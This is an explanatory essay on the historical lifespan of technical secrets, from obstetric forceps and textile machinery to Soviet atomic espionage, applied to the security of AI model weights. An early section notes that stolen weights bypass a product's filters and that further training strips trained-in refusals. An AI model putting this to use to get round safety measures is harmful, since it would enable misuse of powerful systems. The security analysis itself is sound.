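# How long technical secrets have lasted, and what that suggests for AI model weights

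## What counts as the end of a secret

A technical secret is knowledge of how to make or do something that its holder tries to keep from others. Guilds, armies, intelligence agencies and manufacturers have kept such secrets about weapons, ciphers, aircraft and industrial processes for periods ranging from a few months to generations. *Toward a Taxonomy of Secrets*, an article in the US National Security Agency's journal, defines a secret more broadly as any information that one person or organisation wants to keep from another, which may include the fact that the secret exists.

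*Security Classification of Information*, a guide to the American classification system, says that a government generally cannot keep information from an adversary forever, and that classifying it only "buys time". How much time it buys now matters in practice to AI companies, because one of their most valuable secrets, a model's weights, is a file that works for almost anyone who has a copy and the machines to run it.

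### What is in the file

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, represented by a number. Training means feeding the network examples and adjusting these numbers to reduce its mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. When training stops, the developer saves the numbers, which are called the model weights.

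Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. The companies behind the strongest frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) mostly keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet.

Someone who copies a model's weights file gets nearly everything that training produced without doing any of the training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) compared what it takes to reproduce a model with what it takes to use a copied file. Reproducing the model requires the chips, data and algorithmic tricks that went into it, while using the file requires the computing power to run it and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, which might be inferable from the file. RAND's prices are out of date, but they show the difference in scale. GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train,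 while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

In practice a thief needs a bit more than RAND's two items. Frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, so the thief also needs a cluster of suitable chips, software to spread the model across them, and a few engineers who know how to do it. The customer product also has parts outside the model. ChatGPT, as Bengio and colleagues explain, combines several models with an interface, web access and other parts, and a system may include filters that block harmful requests. A thief who takes only the weights has to rebuild the useful parts but avoids the filters. Refusals trained into the model itself are not much of an obstacle either, because further training removes them, as Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier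 AI models*.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that a stolen weights file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". That seems about right for a state or a large company with its own data centre, but too strong for a person with a laptop. The study also points out that a stolen training method improves every model its new owner builds later, whereas a weights file is one finished model, although it may reveal some of the methods behind it.

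### Ideas, know-how and things that can be copied

The contrast between a method and a file is older than computing. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter from the same guide to classification, reprints an illustration that the physicist L. N. Ridenour gave a US Senate committee in February 1946. If Ridenour thinks of a number and keeps it to himself, nobody can find it out unless he tells them. But if he keeps secret how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, other people can still work it out without his help.

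The uranium figure is an idea, meaning a fact or principle that a competent rival could work out alone. Many ideas can also be stated briefly. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that one overheard phone call could be enough to leak the attention mechanism, a central part of the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models.

Know-how is harder to transfer. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers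 about it, yet other laboratories often could not build one without hiring someone from Berkeley.

Dennis's most striking case is the weapons laboratory that the United States set up at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had legitimate access to everything that Los Alamos, the older laboratory, had written down, but the documents were not enough, and their first two nuclear tests failed. The designers were also trying new designs and materials, which makes the cause of the failures less certain.

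General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that the biggest secret was the skill of American workers and managers. He did not expect another country to acquire that skill "in a hurry".

The remaining kind of secret is an object that can be copied, such as a cryptographic key or a computer file. Copying it takes no understanding, and the copy is as good as the original. Model weights belong here. Making them takes ideas and a great deal of know-how, but other people can use them without that know-how. Something similar happened with the polymerase chain reaction, a method for multiplying DNA. Dennis recalls that each laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, laboratories could buy a machine instead.

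Weights partly fit both of Ridenour's categories. The particular numbers are like the number in his head, because no rival will arrive at the same billions of values independently and the file can only come from someone who has it. But a rival can train a different network, with different numbers, that does the same things. Weights also differ from keys in that the owner has no comparable way to disable a stolen copy. The owner of a stolen key can replace it, and the old one will not open new messages.

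### Three end dates

Since a rival can steal a secret without being able to use it, or match it without stealing it, "how long did it last?" has several answers. Three dates cover most of what people mean:

- The first unauthorised copy is the date an outsider first obtained the secret information or file.
- The first rival capability is the date a rival could first do what the secret made possible, by whatever route.
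- Public disclosure is the date the secret became available to anyone who looked.

Suppose a glassmaker perfects a heat-proof glass in 1960. In 1961 a clerk sells the recipe to a competitor, which never manages to make the glass. In 1965 a foreign company that has not seen the recipe develops a glass just as good. In 1990 the glassmaker gives its notebooks to a museum. The secret lasted one year if it ended when the clerk sold the recipe, five if it ended when another company matched the glass, and thirty if it ended when the notebooks went to the museum. For the glassmaker's profits, 1965 mattered most, because that was when it first faced an equal product.

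The dates may come in a different order, and some may never come. A thief who has the chips can gain the capability almost as soon as they copy the model weights, because they do not have to learn a craft first. A rival may also reach the same capability earlier with its own model, in which case the theft adds little.

A secret can also lose its value by becoming obsolete. *Security Classification of Information* estimated that some conventional weapon technologies were obsolete in about five years. Nevo, asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives, said it depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries, the arrival of newer models matters, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the thief wants a model to do a particular kind of damage, it doesn't matter that a newer one exists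 elsewhere.

A government's declassification date is a poor substitute for any of the three. *Toward a Taxonomy of Secrets* describes secrets that officials keep protecting out of habit after the information has come out by other means.

How long a secret lasted is also different from how much of a lead secrecy gave. *Security Classification of Information* measures that lead against the time the information would have taken to spread if nobody had classified it. Foreign engineers might have needed five years to match the glass even with the recipe, in which case hiding it gained the glassmaker nothing.

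### How secrets end

The same guide lists four ways a secret can end: a rival discovers it independently, someone discloses it by accident, someone discloses it on purpose, or the holder releases it. Finer categories are more useful for industrial and AI secrets.

Spying and insider leaks both produce an unauthorised copy. In a leak, a person with legitimate access passes the secret on or publishes it, often without meaning to. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to the guide, estimates that careless people outnumber spies by ten or a hundred to one. The guide says that a major source of leaks is probably project staff discussing their work in places that are not secure.

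People also change employers and take their skills with them. Know-how naturally spreads this way, since the move requires no documents and may not break any law. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted counted former employees among the risks that even the least capable adversary could exploit.

Reverse engineering means working out how something was made by studying the finished product, so selling or deploying a product gives others the chance to do it. Distillation in AI is similar. A developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains some of the stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

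Independent discovery requires no contact with the holder, although a hint helps. Shapin (2021) argues in *Loose Talk* that the destruction of Hiroshima gave away the biggest secret of the atomic bomb, which was that it was possible. Finally, the holder may publish the secret. For weights, this is a deliberate business decision, and once a developer has published them, there is no point in guarding the remaining copies.

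### Base rates, hazards and half-lives

Forecasters use a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, as a starting point. The appendix on unauthorised disclosure gives a simple one, estimated from publicly reported cases: about one in 100,000 Americans with a security clearance deliberately gives secrets to a foreign government. Multiplying this rate by the number of people who know a given secret gives the chance that one of them is a spy, which is about one in 100 for a secret known to 1,000 people. According to the appendix, its constants may be wrong by a factor of ten, so the chance in this example could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The estimate implies that a widely shared secret is at greater risk than a closely held one, but it doesn't cover a stated period of time, so it can't be used to predict when either will end.

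A secret's hazard is the chance per year that it will end, given that it is still intact. If 100 secrets each have a hazard of 10 per cent a year, about 90 are left after one year, 81 after two and 73 after three. Their half-life, the time by which half of them have ended, falls during the seventh year. At 2 per cent a year, the half-life would be about 34 years.

This arithmetic assumes that the hazard stays constant, so a secret that has survived twenty years is as likely to get out in the next year as a new one. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* makes that assumption about conspiracies that need a constant number of people to keep them going, each with a tiny chance of revealing the secret in any period. If 1,000 people each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of revealing a secret, its annual hazard is a little under 10 per cent. An earlier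 paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculated that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would be exposed within decades, and one of hundreds of thousands in less than five years. It counted only exposure from inside. Outsiders also try to steal or match weapon designs and weights files, so a model of this type leaves out much of the danger.

Real hazards probably change over time. Swire (2015) argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that intelligence secrets that once would have lasted 25 or 50 years had become increasingly likely to leak, partly because of information technology. John Foster, a former Pentagon director of research, told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that there could be no "magic formula" for how many years to keep military information classified, because too much depended on events such as the progress of technology and the luck of each side's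 spies. That is a fair objection to predicting how long any one secret will last. It has less force against an average over many secrets, provided those secrets are a fair sample.

### Why the record is a skewed sample

In the 1940s the military journalist Hanson Baldwin held that history showed no military secret could be kept for long. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, replied that this "flies in the face of the facts", and cited the years of work on detecting submarines with sound pulses, which the United States had kept secret through the war. Both men were arguing from the cases they knew. Most people know the spectacular failures that led to a spy trial or a court judgment, so a list drawn up from memory will include too many of them.

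The record also understates how long secrets last because it tends to leave out those that are still intact. Suppose ten secrets all began in 2000. By 2026, four have ended, after two, five, eight and twelve years, and the other six are still secret. A historian who can see only the four will report an average life of just under seven years. But fewer than half of the ten have ended after 26 years, so their half-life is longer than 26 years. If the holders have also hidden the existence of the six remaining secrets, outsiders can't even count them.

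Undetected theft makes secrets look longer-lived than they were. Two weeks before Hiroshima, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon. Stalin seemed unimpressed, and Shapin thinks this was probably because he already knew about it through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the bomb project who was spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs was not arrested until 1950, so anyone who tried before then to date the first unauthorised copy would have missed what he took. The estimate of one spy per 100,000 has the same weakness, since it includes only spies whose cases became public.

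Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. For computer files, the undetected thefts may be the larger problem. Unlike stealing a prototype, copying a weights file leaves the original in place, and the trade publication SecurityWeek has warned that a thief could take and misuse weights without anyone noticing.

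## Craft and factory secrets before 1900

The most famous craft secrets are among the hardest to put dates on. According to the historian Procopius, monks brought silkworm eggs to the Byzantine emperor Justinian around 552. China had by then produced silk for thousands of years, but nobody knows when the secret began. Murano glass has firmer dates. Venice moved its glass furnaces to the island in 1291, apparently because of the risk of fire, and the isolation later made it easier to watch the glassmakers. French agents still hired some of the mirror makers in the 1660s.

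Europeans bought Chinese porcelain for centuries without being able to make it. They could learn little about the clay or the kiln from a finished cup, and few could visit the potteries. In about 1708 Johann Friedrich Böttger and Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus found a recipe of their own in Saxony, and the Meissen factory opened in 1710. When the Jesuit priest François Xavier d'Entrecolles sent home his first long description of the Chinese process in 1712, Meissen could already make porcelain.

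### The Chamberlens' forceps

Obstetric forceps are a pair of curved metal blades that fit around a baby's head so the user can pull the baby out. Jenkins (2019) explains in *Recovering the clinical history of the vectis* that before forceps existed, midwives usually called a surgeon to an obstructed labour only to remove a dead baby with hooks. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons who fled from France to England in 1569, could often use forceps to deliver a living one. Jenkins thinks one of two brothers, Pierre or Peter, probably invented them. No document gives the year, but around 1600 is a reasonable guess.

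For decades the family's rivals did not realise there was anything to steal. In 1634 London's midwives objected to a plan by Peter's son, Dr Peter Chamberlen, to take charge of their training. The Royal College of Physicians backed them and said other physicians and surgeons used iron instruments just as well as he did.

His son Hugh tried to sell the method to the French crown in 1670. François Mauriceau, the leading male midwife in Paris, asked him to deliver a woman with a severely deformed pelvis. Hugh failed, and the woman died. He went home with a copy of Mauriceau's textbook and published an English translation in 1672, according to Phillips (1935), *Men-Midwives of the past*. In the translation, Hugh announced that his family had a secret way of delivering babies without hooks. He apologised for not publishing it, explaining that his father and two brothers also made their living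 from it.

Hugh later sold the forceps to a handful of practitioners, apparently choosing men who worked in different places and would not compete. One of them, James Douglas, used the instrument without supervision in 1702. By his account, one of the blades bent straight after an hour, and he had to leave the woman undelivered. Jenkins thinks the price normally included instruction, which suggests that the Chamberlens knew buyers needed training as well as the tool.

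The last member of the family to practise midwifery died in 1732. A year later Edmund Chapman, an Essex practitioner, wrote that the forceps were "now well known by all the principal men of the profession", and a picture of them appeared in print soon afterwards. Outsiders therefore had the forceps after roughly a century, and the public could read about them after roughly 130 years. A Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, had introduced forceps of his own in the early 1720s, so a rival may first have had the capability a little before publication.

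The secret lasted partly because its holders were relatives or paying customers, all of whom stood to lose money by talking. They also used the forceps in private rooms, and nobody could tell from a healthy baby what instrument had been used. Popular accounts add a huge gilded box and a blindfolded mother. Another story, which Jenkins calls unsubstantiated, is that Hugh sold the secret to a Dutch practitioner, Rogier van Roonhuysen. In 1813, a woman found a box of instruments under a trapdoor in the family's former house in Essex. It contained both forceps and the vectis, a similar tool with a single blade. Until then, people had disagreed about which of the two was the Chamberlens' secret.

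### Huntsman's steel

Benjamin Huntsman, a clockmaker, moved to a village near Sheffield in 1740. After many experiments he learned to melt steel in clay crucibles, which gave a harder metal than the German steel that local cutlers used. He didn't patent the process and relied on secrecy instead.

Benjamin Huntsman's steelmaking process probably stayed secret for ten years at most. MadeHow's *Benjamin Huntsman*, a short popular biography, says that a competitor, Samuel Walker, got hold of it in about 1750, though that date is uncertain. According to legend, Walker dressed as a starving beggar and asked to sleep by the fire in Huntsman's works. Barraclough (1981) warns in *The development of early steelmaking processes* that steelmaking before the mid-nineteenth century is not well documented, and a 1773 book credited the discovery to an unnamed gentleman.

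The theft did not ruin Huntsman. Walker made a great deal of money, but Huntsman made better steel and expanded his business in 1770. At first the Sheffield cutlers had refused to work such hard metal, so he sold it abroad. Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industry, credits the French with first putting it to general use. When French knives made of Huntsman's steel arrived in England, the cutlers asked the government to stop him exporting it. The government did not, and the cutlers had to start buying it. Walker, who got the process, was a neighbour and not one of the customers abroad, who could study the steel as much as they liked.

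### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

Textile machinery was harder to hide because inventors had patented several of the most important machines and mill workers saw them every day. Parliament therefore tried to keep the workers and the machines in the country.

In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy (1973) counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of artisans and the export of machinery. The best known, passed in 1718 but often dated 1719, targeted skilled workers leaving for other countries. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice away a worker in any British or Irish manufacture. Parliament passed further textile acts in 1774, 1781 and 1782, then passed acts covering the metal trades and, in 1799, coal miners. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who persuaded a textile worker to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in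 prison.

The most important machines spun cotton, drawing out the fibres and twisting them into yarn. Richard Arkwright's water frame drew out the fibres with rollers and ran on waterpower. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, worked by hand, let one person spin many threads at once. Samuel Crompton's mule combined the water frame's rollers with the jenny's multiple spindles and made finer, stronger yarn than the jenny. *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom 2025) dates the spread of these machines and of two steam engines, using unpublished notes by Gregory Clark for the continental dates.

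| Machine | Introduced in Britain | First used in continental Europe | Early example in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen steam engine | 1712 | 1721 | 1753, ordered from Britain |
| Spinning jenny | about 1768 | 1772 | 1774–75, built in Philadelphia |
| Water frame | 1769 | 1779 | 1790, Slater's mill in Rhode Island |
| Watt steam engine | about 1775 | 1778 | by 1803, immigrants knew how to build it |
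| Spinning mule | 1779 | 1799 | 1783, shipped to Philadelphia but not assembled |

The machines took a median of nine years to reach the Continent. Rosenbloom concludes that most new British technologies crossed within a decade and that the bans were "largely ineffective". The three textile machines are a better test of the bans than steam engines, which British firms sold to foreign customers on order. The textile machines took four, ten and twenty years to cross.

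How hard each machine was to build probably explains much of that spread. A competent carpenter could build a jenny, but the mule was far more complicated. In April 1775 the *Pennsylvania Magazine* printed an illustration and specification of a jenny made by Christopher Tully of Philadelphia, which already had several improvements on Hargreaves's patented design. Anyone who bought the magazine could study it, regardless of British law.

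### Why drawings were not enough

A spinning mule reached Philadelphia in 1783, only four years after its invention. Joseph Hague, who had built the city's first known spinning jenny, tried to assemble it and failed. Jeremy argues from this case that when a technology was new to a country, the machine was of little use without a mechanic who knew it. Once local people had mastered the basic system, they could learn later improvements from drawings. Model weights lack most of the protection that this need for skilled mechanics gave to new machines.

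Samuel Slater had the experience the Americans needed, having supervised a cotton mill that used Arkwright's frames. In 1788 Pennsylvania awarded £100 to John Hague, possibly a relative of Joseph, for a textile machine. Slater read about the award in a newspaper and decided to leave Derbyshire. He sailed in 1789. Christopher Klein, in a popular account, says he posed as a farmhand. Smithsonian Magazine's *How Industrial Espionage Started America's Cotton Revolution* says that he carried no documents and had memorised everything he could about the machines. That may overstate the feat of memory, since he had run them for a living.

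The Rhode Island merchants William Almy and Moses Brown were already looking for British mechanics. They went into partnership with Slater, and his mill opened in 1790, twenty-one years after Arkwright's patent. Building the frame took skill, but running it took so little that the mill's workforce was ten children and one adult supervisor.

Others had tried to get the water frame without hiring an experienced worker like Samuel Slater. In 1787 Tench Coxe, an American promoter of manufacturing, arranged to smuggle plans out of Britain, but customs officers stopped him. Within a year he got models of the machines by another route. In 1790 William Pollard of Philadelphia applied for a patent on a frame based on Arkwright's. According to Jeremy, Pollard's frame seems to have had two pairs of rollers where Arkwright's had four, which would have seriously limited how far it could draw out the fibres.

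Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, spent several years in Scotland and obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–11. Jeremy ranks this among the most effective industrial espionage in Britain's early mills. But Lowell took several more years to turn what he had seen into a factory. He and his partners founded the Boston Manufacturing Company in 1813 and began production in January 1815. Early power looms tended to snap weak yarn and could not easily switch between types, so the company made a single heavy cloth from coarse yarn.

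American power weaving did not depend on Lowell. In the spring of 1814, a Delaware cotton firm looking for power looms heard of three in Philadelphia. One, belonging to Thomas Siddall, had a device that stopped the loom when the shuttle jammed, which Robert Miller, a Scotsman, had patented in Britain in 1796. Siddall was closely connected with immigrant families from Lancashire, and by 1812 at least 300 British mechanics were working in the Philadelphia area.

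British engineers disagreed about how much a foreigner could learn from drawings. In 1824, London engineers led by Henry Maudslay told a parliamentary committee that the French could copy the new textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk said that a copyist needed a full-size machine and that even a model was not enough. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said that the French had obtained English machines but had "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy sides mostly with the manufacturers, because the London engineers had built hardly any textile machinery. He adds that Maudslay had developed precision metal-cutting tools that foreign workshops did not yet have.

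### How much the bans delayed

The laws were hard to enforce. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, wrote to his mother from Boston in January 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England with his tools without swearing a false oath. He answered with a satirical verse blaming whoever demanded the oath, and they laughed. The letter appears in *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), which concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite officials' great ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog summary of that article, says that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against being caught.

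Foreign governments also tried for decades to obtain British technology. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, supplied the French government with samples, tools, experienced workers and details of English technology. French employers did the same on a smaller scale. Witnesses told the 1824 committee that agents visited English workshops and offered high wages, and that some of the recruits later returned to England for the latest machines and more workers. J. R. Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* finds that France kept acquiring British workers, machinery and methods throughout the eighteenth century despite the 1719 act.

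Private secrecy may have hindered visitors as much as the law did. Many mill owners refused to admit strangers. Zachariah Allen, an American who toured British mills in 1825, found one in Leeds that, like most similar works, was surrounded by high walls. Workers also had reason to keep quiet, because they expected wages to fall if they taught foreigners their trade. One Norfolk manufacturer did let foreigners in, cautiously, reasoning that a really complicated machine would discourage them.

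Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but controlled machinery exports until 1843. For nearly two decades, a mechanic could lawfully go abroad and build a machine that his employer might not be allowed to ship. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the bans had sacrificed the interests of machine makers.

Nobody can say exactly how long the delay was, because nobody knows how fast the machines would have spread if Parliament had done nothing. Losing his plans delayed Coxe by less than a year. Some of the mule's twenty-year delay surely reflects how hard the machine was to build and run. Having the machines was also not enough to compete with Britain. In 1800, a decade after Slater's mill opened, the United States had about 2,000 cotton spindles and Britain had 3.3 million. British cloth was cheaper in America even after the cost of shipping.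 American mills multiplied only after December 1807, when Congress removed the competition by banning trade with Britain and France.

Techniques can spread slowly even when secrecy is not the main obstacle, as they did in ironmaking. Abraham Darby began smelting iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in 1709, but the method did not become common even in Britain until the last quarter of the century. American ironmasters knew about this method and Henry Cort's cheaper way of making wrought iron, introduced in 1783. According to Rosenbloom, they kept using the old methods into the 1830s because they did not have enough cheap coal of the right kind.

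## The atomic bomb, 1939–1949

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the American design by October 1945. For most of those four years, Soviet physicists had the design but lacked the material for a bomb, much like the American ironmasters who knew about smelting with coke but lacked the coal.

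### Trying to keep fission quiet

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy. He published almost at once, although the Nazi government worried him. If each split nucleus gave off enough neutrons to split several more, the reaction would spread through the uranium and might make a bomb possible. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep the idea secret.

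In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) counts only two people who had the idea in the six years before fission became public, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After fission was announced in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week. Szilard meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. He eventually stopped Fermi from publishing, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April 1939, and their April paper reported enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a weapons project followed immediately.

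Szilard had more success keeping later results secret. A reactor, which runs a controlled chain reaction, needs a material that slows neutrons down, and Fermi had found that graphite would work. Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German scientists had ruled graphite out after measuring it incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and they never found the mistake. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

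Szilard's secrecy may not explain the German failure, because Soviet physicists published a correct finding about graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently missed it. Soviet scientists also overlooked a 1940 American paper on neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, until spies drew their attention to plutonium three years later. But they noticed when the names of prominent American physicists disappeared from the journals, and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb.

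### How the Manhattan Project divided up knowledge

General Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, in September 1942. It employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak and, because so many quit, about half a million in all. Most of them built or ran factories. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb can use. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. A much smaller group designed the weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

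The project tried to limit each worker's knowledge to what the job required. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, writes that Los Alamos held technicians to this limit but gave scientific staff broader access and let them attend meetings across divisions. Oscar Seborer, an Army technician who spied for the Soviet Union, worked on the circuit that set off the bomb's detonators simultaneously. Carr thinks Seborer could have learned almost nothing about making plutonium or about the physics of the weapon.

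The same rules could keep a technician ignorant, but they did little to limit Klaus Fuchs. He was a senior theorist, and the project needed its best physicists to understand how the parts fitted together. Before moving to Los Alamos in August 1944, he had worked on gaseous diffusion, the main method of separating uranium at Oak Ridge, so he understood how to produce bomb material as well as how to use it.

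Vetting did not stop Fuchs either. He had been a Communist activist in Germany before he fled the Nazis. The British government vouched for him, and the Americans accepted this without further inquiry, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and did not get on. Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that Groves was particularly anxious to hide the project's huge budget from Congress, which may have drawn effort away from looking for Soviet agents. Groves's security staff tapped telephones and read letters, but Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015) notes that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos.

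### What the spies took, and when

The first important leak came from London. In July 1941 a British committee produced the MAUD report, which summarised what British scientists knew about building a bomb. John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary, sent Moscow a summary of the report in September. American scientists did not learn of the British results until about the same time, because the head of the American uranium committee had filed his copy without showing it to them.

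Fuchs offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1941 or 1942. He said in his 1950 confession (The National Archives, *Klaus Fuchs confesses*) that he had at first intended only to tell the Russians that work on the bomb was under way. He later gave them the design. Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, passed on sketches of the parts he worked on.

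They mostly described implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb. Explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a chain reaction can run through it. Shaped charges called lenses focus the blast, and an initiator at the centre supplies the first neutrons.

| When the Soviet Union learned it | Source | Information |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Cairncross | Summary of the MAUD report |
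| March 1943 | probably Fuchs | Reactors can run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb |
| October 1944 to March 1945 | Hall and perhaps others | Implosion as a way to set off a bomb |
| Before the July 1945 test | Fuchs | The planned test date |
| September 1945 | Greenglass | The lenses and initiator |
| October 1945 | Fuchs | Very detailed account of the implosion bomb |

Most of these dates come from Ord. The warning about the test appears in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet programme. Spies handed over about 10,000 pages in total.

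The date of the first unauthorised copy depends on which secret is meant. The Soviet Union had the British case for a bomb almost four years before anyone had built one. It had the idea of implosion months before the July 1945 test and a full description of the weapon about three months after it. The first rival bomb came nearly four years after that description.

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves had commissioned it because he expected scientists to talk after the war and wanted to make clear what they could and could not discuss. The report left out implosion. Its first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed that sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers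 compared the two editions sentence by sentence and noticed the deletion.

The public learned about the spies much more slowly. British authorities arrested Fuchs in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet cables that pointed to him. According to Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019), people outside government knew of only two Los Alamos spies, Fuchs and Greenglass, until 1995. The release of the cables that year exposed Hall, and Klehr and Haynes identified Seborer in 2019. Historians have probably also counted a spy who was not real. Ord lists a physicist code-named Perseus, but Carr says that scholars increasingly think he never existed.

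The project's spies also show a weakness in using an average rate to predict leaks. The appendix on unauthorised disclosure gives a base rate of one spy per 100,000 cleared Americans. At that rate, the project's half a million workers would include about five spies. Historians have named at least six: the four at Los Alamos, plus George Koval and Russell McNutt, who took information about Oak Ridge. The total is close to the estimate, but Los Alamos had only a few thousand scientists, so the rate there was dozens of times higher. The Soviet Union wanted what the scientists at Los Alamos knew, and many talented scientists of the time sympathised with it.

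### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Before the United States had a bomb, American officials began estimating how long their lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of wartime research, warned that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. They also thought a free country could not keep the secret for long, and Bush feared that trying would provoke the Soviet Union into an extraordinary effort of its own.

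The table gives the main forecasts. The last column counts from the date of each forecast unless the forecaster said otherwise.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3–4 years | 1947–48 |
| Mid-1945 | Groves | 20 years | 1965 |
| 28 September 1945 | Groves | 3 years for the science and 5 for industry with a major effort; 7–10 years at a peacetime pace | 1950–55 |
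| 9 October 1945 | Groves | 5–20 years, depending on effort and secrecy | 1950–65 |
| 18 October 1945 | Szilard | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years if in complete secrecy, probably 20 | 1960–65 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years | 1951 |
| 31 October 1946 | Intelligence estimate ORE 3/1 | Production between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 |
| June 1948 | Groves | At least 10 years from August 1945, even with American blueprints | 1955 or later |
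| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 |

Bush and Conant's prediction was one or two years too early if they were counting from when they wrote, and almost exactly right if they were counting from the American test. Nearly everyone else expected the Soviet bomb later than it came.

Groves had talked to the companies that built his plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, quotes a DuPont official who had seen Soviet mechanics at a Moscow ammonia plant let machinery "pound itself to death". On 1 June 1945 four industrialists spoke to the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials planning atomic policy. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant without American know-how, including five to develop the fine barriers that separated the uranium.

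Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, gave a better estimate. He said the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if it already had the basic plans. Soviet agents were supplying such information, but neither Carpenter nor Groves allowed for it. After the meeting, the committee assumed an American lead of three to ten years in production plants. By September, the acting Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, had told President Truman that the experts expected a Soviet bomb in four to twenty years. The right answer fell barely within that range, which was too wide to show how urgently the United States needed an agreement on controlling the weapon.

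Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, argues that Groves was right that uranium shortages and damaged heavy industry would hold up the Soviet programme, but underestimated how much Stalin would make the rest of the economy sacrifice. In 1948 Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that a full set of Manhattan Project blueprints would not get the Soviet Union a bomb within ten years, and pointed out that the drawings for Oak Ridge alone would weigh more than 230 tons. Houghton criticises Groves for assuming that the Soviet Union would build everything the way the Americans had.

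The physicists knew many of their Soviet counterparts from before the war and respected them. Bethe and Seitz also considered a country's motives, technical ability and access to uranium. Their estimate was off by about two years, which was good for a public article, but Gordin thinks they were partly lucky. As Bethe and Seitz expected, Soviet scientists could solve the physics quickly, but most of the delay came from obtaining uranium and building up industry.

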